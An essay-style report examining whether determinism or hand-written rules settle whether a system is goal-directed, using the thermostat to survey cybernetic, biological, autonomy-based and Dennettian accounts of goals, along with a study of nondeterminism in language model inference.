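# Does Determinism or Rule-Based Design Settle Whether a System Is Goal-Directed?

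## What the claim says and the distinctions it runs together

A system is goal-directed if what it does depends on what would bring about some outcome. A person walking to a shop is goal-directed, and most people would say a cat stalking a bird is too. Machines are harder to classify. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and AI researchers have each proposed ways of deciding which machines pursue goals, and the proposals conflict.

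Many people use the rule of thumb that a device following fixed rules, such as a thermostat, has no goals, while a system that learned its behaviour, such as a game-playing program that improved by trial and error, may have some. The rule is appealing because the thermostat is much easier to explain. An engineer can point to the part that makes it switch on, so it seems unnecessary to add that it was trying to warm the room. Nobody can explain so briefly why a trained network made one move rather than another.

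The phrase "fixed rules" covers several properties. Whether a system is deterministic, whether people wrote its rules, and whether it pursues a goal are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle another without further argument.

### The thermostat, and some vocabulary

This report uses a simple thermostat as its standard example. It measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on when the reading falls below one value, say 19°C, and switches it off when the reading rises above another, say 21°C. Between those values it leaves the heating as it was, which stops the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. So at 20°C its output depends on its internal state, which records whether the heating is already on. The thermostat is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state.

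A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does, however that mapping came about. The term covers both the thermostat's policy, which fits in a sentence, and a large neural network's, which takes billions of numbers to store. In a hand-written controller, people specify the policy as explicit rules or equations. A learned policy comes from training on data or reward. Many learned policies are "frozen", meaning they stop changing once they go into use.

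The thermostat also works by feedback, meaning that its output changes the quantity it measures. Heating warms the room, and the warmer reading shuts the heating off. The website Living Control Systems describes the same arrangement in a car's cruise control, which feeds the engine more fuel when the car is below the chosen speed and less when it is above. A controller's set point is the value it acts to maintain, which for the thermostat is about 20°C. A utility function, by contrast, is a numerical ranking of outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a robot taxi that scores possible routes for time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the best total. Anyone could write a utility function for the thermostat too, with a score that drops as the room gets further from 20°C, but nothing inside the device computes it.

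*The Road to Wanting*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It about how machines might come to want things, notes that the thermostat does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from results. If its thermometer sticks at a cold reading, the heating keeps running. The stuck thermometer raises a further difficulty, because someone who grants the thermostat a goal still has to say whether that goal is a warm room or a warm reading. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the general point that people can draw the boundary of a thermostat, and describe its goal, in several ways.

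### Who holds the view, and in what form

The rule of thumb still appears in current research. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". One of his examples of a non-agent is a Kubernetes operator, a program that watches a cluster of computers and, much like a thermostat, applies a known series of corrections whenever the cluster drifts from the state its owners declared. He excludes it because a developer fixed its policy in advance. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, write that a thermostat, unlike animals or learning systems, "merely reacts".

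Sources, including government ones, disagree about whether simple rule-following systems can be agents or have goals. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum background* contrasts older technology, which digitised processes, with agentic systems that "pursue outcomes". Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), for the state of New South Wales, counts simple rule-followers as agents. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a framework from biology, treats the claim that thermostats cannot have goals as a common objection and rejects it.

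Surprisingly, even people who exclude the thermostat give the rule of thumb little support. Foster concedes that a trained model is itself a fixed function while in use. He cares about whether a system works out its course of action at the time, from a goal it has just received, and he treats this as a matter of degree. His definition also requires memory that persists across interactions, so a language model on its own doesn't meet it, even though it has been trained.

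Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, reaches a similar result for a different reason. He requires an agent to weigh how much a situation matters. A thermostat only compares a reading with a threshold, so it does not qualify. Neither does a chatbot without lasting memory, which he puts in the same category. A program that learned a game by playing against itself does qualify, and he says its goals "are its own". Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt when its actions start having different effects. Their objection is to inflexibility, which a hand-written program could in principle avoid.

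Kagan and colleagues give the most explicit test. They sort systems into three classes: those that respond without memory, those that have memory but process information by an unchanging rule, and those whose rule changes as a result of their own past outputs. Only the third class, they argue, can contain agents, though membership does not guarantee agency. Membership does not depend on learning. Their worked example of the third class is an electronic component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity according to equations they wrote, and they say it involves no learning. A frozen image classifier would fail the test even though it did learn. Their thermostat example is also odd, because in the simulation a timer flips the switch regardless of the input, which removes the feedback that makes a thermostat interesting.

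Butlin's philosophy paper *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) makes the most careful case for learning. It starts from Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can bring behaviour under the control of thought. For example, a bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state that tends to occur when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird comes to peck when the state occurs, and it does so because the state indicates pellets. For Dretske, that history makes the pecking an action.

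Butlin thinks Dretske's account counts too many systems as agents. It would include AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned from correctly labelled pictures. Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning what an output makes possible later. AlexNet doesn't meet this condition, since its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, does meet it, because its training method assigns credit for a high score to the earlier moves that made the score reachable. Butlin counts DQN as an agent even after its policy is frozen, because its moves still result from that kind of learning. He does not count a planning program whose programmers supplied its model of the world, or a network trained to copy DQN move for move.

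This last verdict is a strong claim, because it means two systems can behave identically, now and in every future situation, while only one has goals. The argument also has a gap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why the link between internal state and behaviour has to come from learning and could not come from evolution or design. Butlin first answers that otherwise thermostats and some plants would be agents. He calls this answer simple but unsatisfying, suggests that agents may also need some independence from what their designers knew, and then grants Dretske the point so that he can move on to his own argument. That is reasonable for his purposes, but we can't use the premise to decide whether thermostats have goals, because the case for it assumes they don't.

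### Four distinctions

At least four contrasts hide behind the opposition between thermostats and learning systems.

Whether a system is deterministic or random doesn't depend on whether people wrote its rules by hand. On early Ethernet networks, computers shared a cable, and when two of them transmitted at once, each waited a random time before trying again. Engineers wrote that rule, including its use of a random number. A trained neural network can give the same output every time it receives the same input, even though its behavior was learned rather than written by hand.

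Whether a system's rules were written by hand or learned also doesn't determine whether it is reactive, meaning that it chooses each action from present input without searching through possible futures. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched ahead using rules that its engineers had largely written by hand. Foster mentions Remote Agent, spacecraft software that was making plans in response to goals and changing conditions a quarter of a century ago. DQN learned to play Atari games entirely through training, but as Butlin points out, it does little reasoning about any given move. It takes the screen as input, estimates how much score each action will lead to, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

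Complexity also varies independently. Deep Blue was a huge hand-written system, while a program that learns can be hardly more complicated than a thermostat. In a bandit problem, for example, the task is to find out which of several options gives the highest average reward. A program for this may simply keep a running average for each option and favour the highest. Butlin denies that systems like this are generally agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next.

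The thermostat is deterministic, hand-written, reactive and simple, while a modern language model seems to sit towards the other end of most of these four scales. If one has goals and the other does not, we cannot tell from this comparison alone which difference is responsible.

### The same model, with and without determinism

Language models offer an unusually clear test of determinism. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. The output should then be the same every time, but in practice it often varies.

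Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, investigated why language models can give different outputs to the same prompt at temperature zero. In one test, Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

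The differences came from how computers add. They round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it may return 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large numbers from each other first, the 0.1 is kept. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the sums, known as kernels, add in a different order for different batch sizes. Occasionally the resulting tiny difference changes which token scores highest, and the texts diverge from there.

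He replaced these routines with versions that keep to one order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions then came out identical.

The repair slows the model down. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the better of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the method built into SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, with an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the original. The SGLang version also lets users fix the seed, the number from which software generates its seemingly random choices, so that outputs repeat even at temperatures above zero.

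He tested one prompt on one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence of how much language models vary in general, but that hardly matters here. The repair changed only the order of some additions and left the training, learned parameters and prompt the same. Determinism therefore cannot be what separates learned systems from hand-written ones. And if determinism ruled out goals, any goals the model had would have disappeared when an engineer replaced its addition routines, which is hard to believe.

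The experiment also shows that whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. He notes that the server would have returned the same results given exactly the same set of requests from all its users, so in that sense it was deterministic all along. It looked random to each user because that user could not see the other requests.

### Neighbouring questions, and what evidence could settle this one

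People tend to confuse whether a system has goals with whether it is conscious, has free will, or is morally responsible. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, holds that the lower forms of goal-seeking need only persistence and some flexibility in how the goal is reached. Free will concerns whether an agent could have done otherwise, or is the source of its choices in a deep enough sense. Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone may fairly blame or praise the agent, and a hungry spider can pursue a fly without being open to blame.

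Helen Steward argues that no agents of any kind could exist in a deterministic world. According to Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism*, she means this to cover cows and spiders as well as people. Even if she is right, her claim does not support the rule of thumb, because it is about whether the past fixes everything that happens afterwards. In a deterministic universe, it would rule out the learning system and the cat as agents, as well as the thermostat.

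The remaining questions are whether hand-written rules exclude goals and whether learning makes goals possible, and several kinds of evidence bear on them. Philosophical argument can clarify what counts as having a goal, such as whether holding a temperature steady is enough, or whether it is enough that attributing goals to a system predicts what it does. Mathematics can establish whether a fixed rule is ever the best way to pursue an outcome. Records of behaviour can show how well a proposed goal accounts for what a system did, though systems built very differently may produce the same record. Interventions, which deliberately change a system or its surroundings to see what else changes, can distinguish such systems. For example, a researcher can change what an action leads to and see whether the system still takes it. Inspecting a program or a trained network can reveal whether anything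 inside it represents outcomes and compares them. Systems in use, such as an aircraft controller and pricing software, show what fixed rules can do once they act on the world, and whether attributing a goal to the system would have helped anyone predict the result.

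## Arguments from feedback: whether holding a target is having a goal

A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C whether the night is mild or freezing. From the 1940s to the early 1970s, many scientists and philosophers thought that this kind of self-correction explained what goals are. The idea owes most to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

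### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and his co-authors define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They look only at what affects the thing and what it does in response, deliberately ignoring how it works inside. They then sort behaviour in four steps.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" starts by separating active behaviour, where an object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, where it doesn't. A thrown object is passive. So is a soaring bird, because the energy for its flight comes from the air.

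"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. The paper admits that this definition is vague but argues for keeping the concept of purpose. When someone decides to drink from a glass of water, they choose the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. Only some machines are purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to behave randomly, and a clock serves its maker's purpose but does not move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does, so the paper counts it as having a purpose of its own.

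"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour that uses feedback and behaviour that doesn't. Feedback here means negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does next. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but too quick for any correction, so it doesn't use feedback. The paper reserves the word "teleological", which traditionally describes explanations in terms of ends, for purposeful behaviour that uses feedback. It also describes how feedback can fail. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect and swing ever more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, do much the same when they lift a glass of water, and spill it.

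The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

The essay never mentions a thermostat, but under its classification a thermostat and its heater are together clearly active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and non-predictive. The classification does not depend on whether people wrote the rules or the system learned them. Its authors thought that learning in any robot of their day would be "quite rudimentary", yet they still attributed purposes to machines.

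"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is equally direct about determinism, stating that "teleology is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". People had thought purpose and determinism conflicted because they took a purpose to be a cause lying in the future, as if the caught mouse pulled the cat towards it. The paper drops that idea. It says little in defence of its claim, but the thermostat supports it. The present temperature reading switches the heating on, so the warm room an hour from now doesn't have to cause anything.

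One of their examples, though, conflicts with their claim that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. The snake at least saw the frog before it struck. But they also count as purposeful a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp even though it cannot detect light. That machine never receives a signal from the lamp, and it is hard to see why the purpose belongs to the machine and not to whoever aimed it.

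### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked nearly every definition in the essay. He pointed out that a perfectly still object with other things moving around it, such as a parked car in traffic, would count as behaving. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation" with another object. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost any process ends with things in some relation. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

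Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to their critic the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their essay. They continued to judge purpose by what an observer can see. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car following a man to run him down. An onlooker could recognise the pursuit without knowing whether the car had a driver.

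They also argued that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. A weapon, for example, might persistently seek out targets that nobody meant it to hit. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine's apparent goal is only a human purpose, because here the machine's behaviour conflicts with the human purpose. Elsewhere in the reply they conceded more, now allowing purpose to come in degrees and extending it to some passive things, including a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel.

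In a rejoinder, Taylor offered his own definition, on which purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about, though neither has to be conscious. He also noted that Ralph Barton Perry had defended almost the same thesis he was attacking in 1917, with the thermostat among his examples. Taylor's most lasting objection concerned goals that do not exist. Someone who searches a house for a letter that burned years ago obviously has a purpose, but the letter sends no signals that could provide feedback, and the search never arrives at a final condition involving it.

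Taylor's own definition rules out the thermostat only if we already know that thermostats have no desires, and whether they do is close to the original question. The example of the missing letter is harder to answer, because it is a clear case of purpose that the 1943 definition leaves out.

### Three stricter definitions

The 1943 approach also risked counting too many things as goal-directed. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there if nudged. Garson's *Function and Teleology* lists a swinging pendulum and a stretched piece of elastic as similar cases. Almost any system has some resting state that it can reach from several starting points. If that were enough for having a goal, calling a system goal-directed would tell us almost nothing about it.

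In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a definition of goal-directedness that he called directive correlation. One earlier event shapes both the circumstances and the system's response, and over a range of such events the two fit together in a way that produces the goal. For a homing torpedo, the target ship's current position affects where the ship will be in a minute and, through the torpedo's sensor, how the torpedo steers. Had the ship been somewhere else, both would have been different, but they would still have matched, and the torpedo would still have hit. Sommerhoff added that the response and the circumstances must be able to vary independently. The torpedo meets this condition because no physical law links its rudder to a distant ship without the sensor.

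The thermostat also passes the test. On a cold night the room loses heat faster, and the thermostat responds to the lower temperature reading by running the heating for longer. The marble fails because its position in the bowl fixes the force that sends it back, so there is no separate response that could have failed to match the displacement.

R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity in 1953, meaning that a system can reach the same goal in many different circumstances, often by different routes. A torpedo has a good deal of plasticity, since its target may dodge in any direction. A thermostat has less because it can only turn the heating on or off, though that lets it cope with many kinds of weather. The marble also has some, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim, though it can't return to the bowl once outside it. Braithwaite treated plasticity as a matter of degree, so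 one could accept that the marble has a very small amount.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, a system's tendency to keep heading for its goal by making up for disturbances. Suppose a system is in a goal state G, its parts are in states A, B and C, and a change in A alone would take the system out of G. On Nagel's definition, roughly, the system is directed towards G if, when A changes, B or C changes in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back. The definition also covers changes in the surroundings, and the wider the range of changes a system can make up for, the more strongly directed it is.

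Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90% because the muscles release more water into the blood when it falls and the kidneys remove more when it rises. A thermostat also fits his account. If the temperature outside falls from 10°C to 0°C, a 20°C room loses heat about twice as fast, because the difference between indoors and outdoors has doubled, and the heating has to run about twice as much of the time. If the heating was already running more than half the time, it can't replace all the lost heat and the room gets colder, so 0°C is outside the range in which the system can hold 20°C.

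Like Sommerhoff, Nagel required the controlling parts to be independently variable. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms reduce the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any position of the arms. Someone can likewise cut the wire between a thermostat's sensor and its switch, or between a torpedo's sensor and its rudder, but the marble has no such connection to cut.

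This condition sorts all three examples as most people would. It also picks out a real feature, a connection that the laws of physics alone did not supply. The connection counts whether it came from an engineer, evolution or training, so the condition supports neither half of the rule of thumb. But it is not obvious why a connection that someone could cut should give a system a goal, and the condition seems to be there mainly to exclude the marble.

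Nagel also thought that statements about goals could be translated into statements about mechanisms, with only a difference of emphasis. If he was right, pointing to the part that switches the heating on explains how a thermostat pursues its goal and doesn't show that it has none.

### Goals that are never reached

None of this addresses Taylor's missing letter. Suppose someone leaves a window open in January, and the thermostat keeps the heating on all day while the room never gets above 12°C. Its behaviour that day would look the same if its target were 15°C or 25°C, or if the switch had jammed on.

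An obvious repair is to define a system's goal by what it would do in other circumstances, but this fails if the goal changes with the circumstances. If someone shut the window, the heating would stop at 21°C, which shows that 21°C is its target. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used the example of a dog that is stuck in a cave and paws at the door. We might say that it wants to leave because it would go out if the door opened. But the door might open on a freezing wind and the dog might change its mind, and we would then wrongly conclude from the test that it had wanted to stay. We could add "provided its goal doesn't change", but then the definition would contain the word it was meant to explain.

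A thermostat follows a fixed rule, so an engineer can work out from the wiring what it would do with the window shut, without mentioning goals. This repair is therefore easy to apply to a simple hand-written controller but difficult to apply to an animal.

Another repair is to require an inner representation of the goal. As Garson reports, Manier and Adams argued in the 1970s that a feedback system is directed at a goal because such a representation governs it, whether or not the system reaches the goal. The searcher still has an idea of the letter even though the letter no longer exists. In a thermostat, the dial setting can serve as the representation. But it is hard to say what makes a dial setting a representation. If the answer is that its function is to stand for a temperature, we need an account of functions that doesn't depend on goals.

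The biologist Ernst Mayr held a related view, that a process is goal-directed when an internal program guides it towards an end. He was thinking mainly of genes, and Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers the genetic program at best a metaphor, because what genes do depends so much on their surroundings. That criticism doesn't apply to a hand-written controller, which often has a literal program. On Mayr's general idea, a program written in advance would be a reason to attribute a goal to a system, whereas the rule of thumb treats it as a reason not to.

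Okasha also considers why philosophers of biology largely lost interest in goal-directedness. The decline of cybernetics may be part of the reason, and biologists talk about functions all the time but much less about goals. He cites Garson's suggestion that the attempts to define goal-directedness had conceptual shortcomings. In Okasha's own view, definitions of Nagel's kind have arguably failed, because none could exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process and allow for failure all at once. He is also struck by how varied the supposed examples are, including a tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon finding the stream where it hatched, and an engine running at a steady speed. Understanding how one of these works doesn't help explain the others. Perhaps all they share is that they remind people of deliberate action.

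People can be fooled in this way. Portia spiders take detours to reach prey they can no longer see, and they seem to survey the ground before setting off. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view.

Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes have something in common inside, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one definition to cover both tadpoles and engines, but much less of a problem for calling a thermostat goal-directed. Okasha says that one way to produce goal-directed behaviour is to hold an inner state representing the goal, compare it with the actual state and then change the actual state. A thermostat with a dial does something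 very like this. It is often far harder to find out whether a trained network does.

### Looking to history or to the surroundings

Larry Wright looked for the answer in a system's history. He held that a system does something for the sake of a result if doing it tends to produce that result and the system does it because of that tendency. The marble fails the second condition, because gravity would pull it down whatever rolling tended to achieve. The thermostat meets both conditions, at least if we count its design history, since an engineer chose the switching rule because it keeps rooms warm. The torpedo passes for the same reason. A learned policy also passes, because training keeps the behaviour that led to reward.

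Wright's account therefore gives hand-written and learned systems the same standing, whereas Butlin's accepts only a history of learning. But Wright's account has the awkward consequence that if lightning struck a scrapyard and assembled a working thermostat, the thermostat would have no goal, even though it would heat a room as well as any other.

Wright also argued that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day, and experiments with artificial lights can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright took constant light to be the goal of this movement and a steady oxygen supply to be its function. Okasha points out that the real benefit is probably avoiding predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ.

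The same distinction helps answer whether a thermostat aims at a warm room or a warm reading. If you hold a candle to the sensor, the heating goes off and the room cools. The device holds the reading steady, although people installed it to keep the room warm.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea locate a system's guidance in the larger structures that surround it, which they call fields. A dung beetle steers by the polarised light of the sky to get away from the dung pile before other beetles steal its ball. When researchers used small shields to block beetles' view overhead, the beetles could not find their way. Babcock and McShea argue that the machinery in the beetle's head is necessary but can't supply the guidance, because only the light carries information about direction.

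They accept Nagel's persistence and plasticity as the marks of a goal, but they don't exclude simple physical cases as he wanted to. In their view, a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed because gravity directs it to the bottom, and the marble would presumably count too. A torpedo follows the sound or light coming from its target, and a thermostat responds to the air around it.

To be an agent, however, a system has to contain the fields that direct it. A swimmer caught in a current moves away from the shore without acting as an agent, while someone who swims out to escape noisy children is directed by their own wants. A bacterium moving towards food has at least a little agency, and a rock has next to none. Babcock and McShea hold that determinism would not undermine this kind of agency.

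The account explains well why outside guidance makes behaviour robust, but it is less useful for telling machines apart. A thermostat and a brick may sit in the same warm air, but only the thermostat controls the heating. Babcock and McShea grant that we cannot tell from the field alone whether something will behave in a goal-directed way, and that we have to know about its internal mechanisms. We then still have to ask which mechanisms matter.

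### Goals of a system's own

Many people feel that all these definitions miss something, because a thermostat has no stake in the room's temperature. In the 1950s and 1960s, Hans Jonas and other philosophers complained that cybernetics had left out the individual that has the purposes and that benefits when they are achieved. The autonomy view, as biologists and philosophers now call it, holds that a real goal must arise from a system's work to keep itself going.

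Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain this with the heart. The liver, lungs and veins depend on the heart pumping blood, and the heart depends on them. A heart that pumps too slowly is doing badly by a standard that comes from the body itself. A thermostat has no such standard, so if it lets the pipes freeze, that is bad only for the owner. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, cite a similar argument by Nicholson (2013) that users and designers give a thermostat or a hammer its purpose, whereas the parts of an organism serve the system that keeps those parts working.

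López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but they object to calling them all agents on that basis, because the standards involved come from different sources. They distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures it depends on, from goal-directedness, in which it acts in ways that favour its own survival. Agency also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with the world in anticipation of possible futures.

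Barandiaran and Rama set out three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system has to start an action in relation to the goal, adjust the action or change strategy when something interferes, and end it sensibly, either by registering success or by giving up in a coherent way. A thermostat does some of this, since it starts heating when the room is cold and stops when it is warm. But it has no other strategy and never gives up, so if a window is open and the room stays cold, it keeps the heating on until the fuel runs out.

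The autonomy view is the most principled ground for denying that thermostats have goals, but it also excludes most learned policies. DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, does nothing to maintain itself. People keep its computer running, engineers chose the score as its reward, and losing a game does it no harm. A bacterium could qualify as having goals without ever having learned anything, so on this view learning is not what gives a system goals.

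There may be some room for machines. Barandiaran and Rama hold that habits, as well as bodies, can maintain themselves, as a river deepens the bed that channels it. In their view, a single habit is not enough, but a web of interdependent habits can set its own standards of success and failure. A frozen policy would fail even this test, because using it doesn't strengthen or weaken anything in it. A system that kept learning in use might come closer. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn against using purpose that comes from within to separate every organism from every possible machine.

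The main weakness of the autonomy view is that whether a system has a goal doesn't seem to depend on where the goal came from. Breeders gave sheepdogs their urge to herd, and a shepherd decides where the sheep should go, but the dog is still trying to get them there. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Defenders can say that the sting maintains the colony, but the bee's behaviour seems aimed at the intruder whether or not that is true. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon is even harder for the view to accommodate. Nobody gave it the goal of hitting the wrong targets, and hitting them does nothing to keep the weapon in existence, but people nearby would still have good reason to work out what it was aiming at. The autonomy view explains well what it is for success to matter to a system, but it doesn't show that anything must matter to a system for it to pursue a target.

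If structure matters more than origin, the usual ranking of chatbots above thermostats may be backwards. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that a thermostat has the structure of an agent and that a chatbot lacks it. A thermostat has a target temperature, senses how far the room is from it and acts to close the gap. A chatbot that answers a single question produces its text and stops, without checking whether the answer had any effect. But this difference depends on how people use the model. A programmer can write a short loop that has a frozen language model edit some code, runs the tests, returns the error messages to the model and repeats until the tests pass. The combined system has a target and acts on its distance from it, and its feedback loop consists of a few lines of hand-written rules.

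## Arguments from prediction: whether a useful description makes a goal real

Under definitions based on feedback or self-maintenance, whether a machine has a goal depends on its structure or history. Daniel Dennett started instead with the person trying to predict the machine's behavior. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its moves.

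### Three ways to predict a machine

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms and eventually opens an electrical contact. Someone who knows the metals' properties can calculate when that will happen. The physical stance is also the one to use for breakdowns, such as a corroded contact.

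Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job. They predict that the standard thermostat will turn the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, whether it contains a metal strip or a chip. They predict a chess computer's moves by following its program's instructions step by step.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. As Dennett (1981) explains in *True Believers*, they work out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and then what it ought to want. They then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On this approach, we would say that a chess computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so it won't leave its queen where you can take it for nothing. We would say that a thermostat wants the room at about 20°C and believes that it is colder, so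 it will turn on the heating.

By 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict by tracing the instructions. An opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to look for the strongest one and assume the computer would find it. This often leaves several candidates, but it still narrows the options considerably. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

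The intentional stance does worse than the design stance for the thermostat. If the room is at 19.5°C and the heating is off, someone who knows only that the thermostat wants 20°C would expect the heating to come on, but the rule leaves it off. Saying instead that the thermostat is content with anything from 19°C to 21°C corrects the prediction, but this description of the goal contains the same two numbers as the rule, so it saves no effort.

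Dennett argued that the intentional stance works for chess computers regardless of their origin or "the determinacy or indeterminacy of their operations". His argument therefore applies to both parts of the rule of thumb, rule-based design and determinism. A programmer who wrote every line of a chess program and still loses to it has the same reason to predict its moves by attributing goals to it as someone playing a trained network. Using random numbers to break ties between equally good moves wouldn't change that reason.

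In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps us predict its behaviour, and left aside whether it really has them. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. The later claim risks counting everything as a believer. We could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and invented the beliefs to fit. The same test excludes the marble in the bowl, since anyone familiar with gravity knows where it will end up. But an engineer could object that we also know what the thermostat will do without ascribing beliefs to it.

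### Goals in a deterministic world

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses John Conway's Game of Life to show how goals and a fixed law can be compatible. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. These rules alone determine every later state of the grid from its current one.

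Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. Five cells in the right shape form a "glider", which reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, because cells only switch on and off. But someone who recognises a glider can predict, without calculating the state of any individual cell, that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 ticks if nothing gets in its way.

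Streams of gliders can carry signals, and in principle they can form a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett quotes an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre across, the screen would be about three kilometres wide.

Someone watching this screen could predict it cell by cell. They could also describe it as a set of gliders, a computer moving between internal states, or a chess player about to take a rook because this leads to checkmate. With the chess description, they can predict what happens by thinking briefly about White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. But the prediction is sometimes wrong, because the program may blunder or stray debris may wreck the machine.

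These descriptions are compatible, because the chess description would conflict with the law only if capturing the rook required some cell to break the law, and it doesn't. The same giant computer could run a hand-written chess program or a frozen network that had learned the game, and every cell would follow the same law in both cases. So a fixed law governing every cell doesn't settle whether either player has a goal.

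Dennett argues that a goal can be a cause, in reply to the worry that only the cells are. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing the typeface. In his view, finding a difference of this kind, which we can vary and test, is finding a cause, even though physics also governs every passer-by.

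### What a thermostat would need in order to believe something

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defends ascribing beliefs and a goal to a thermostat. He gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on. He admits that he is partly being provocative and that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it.

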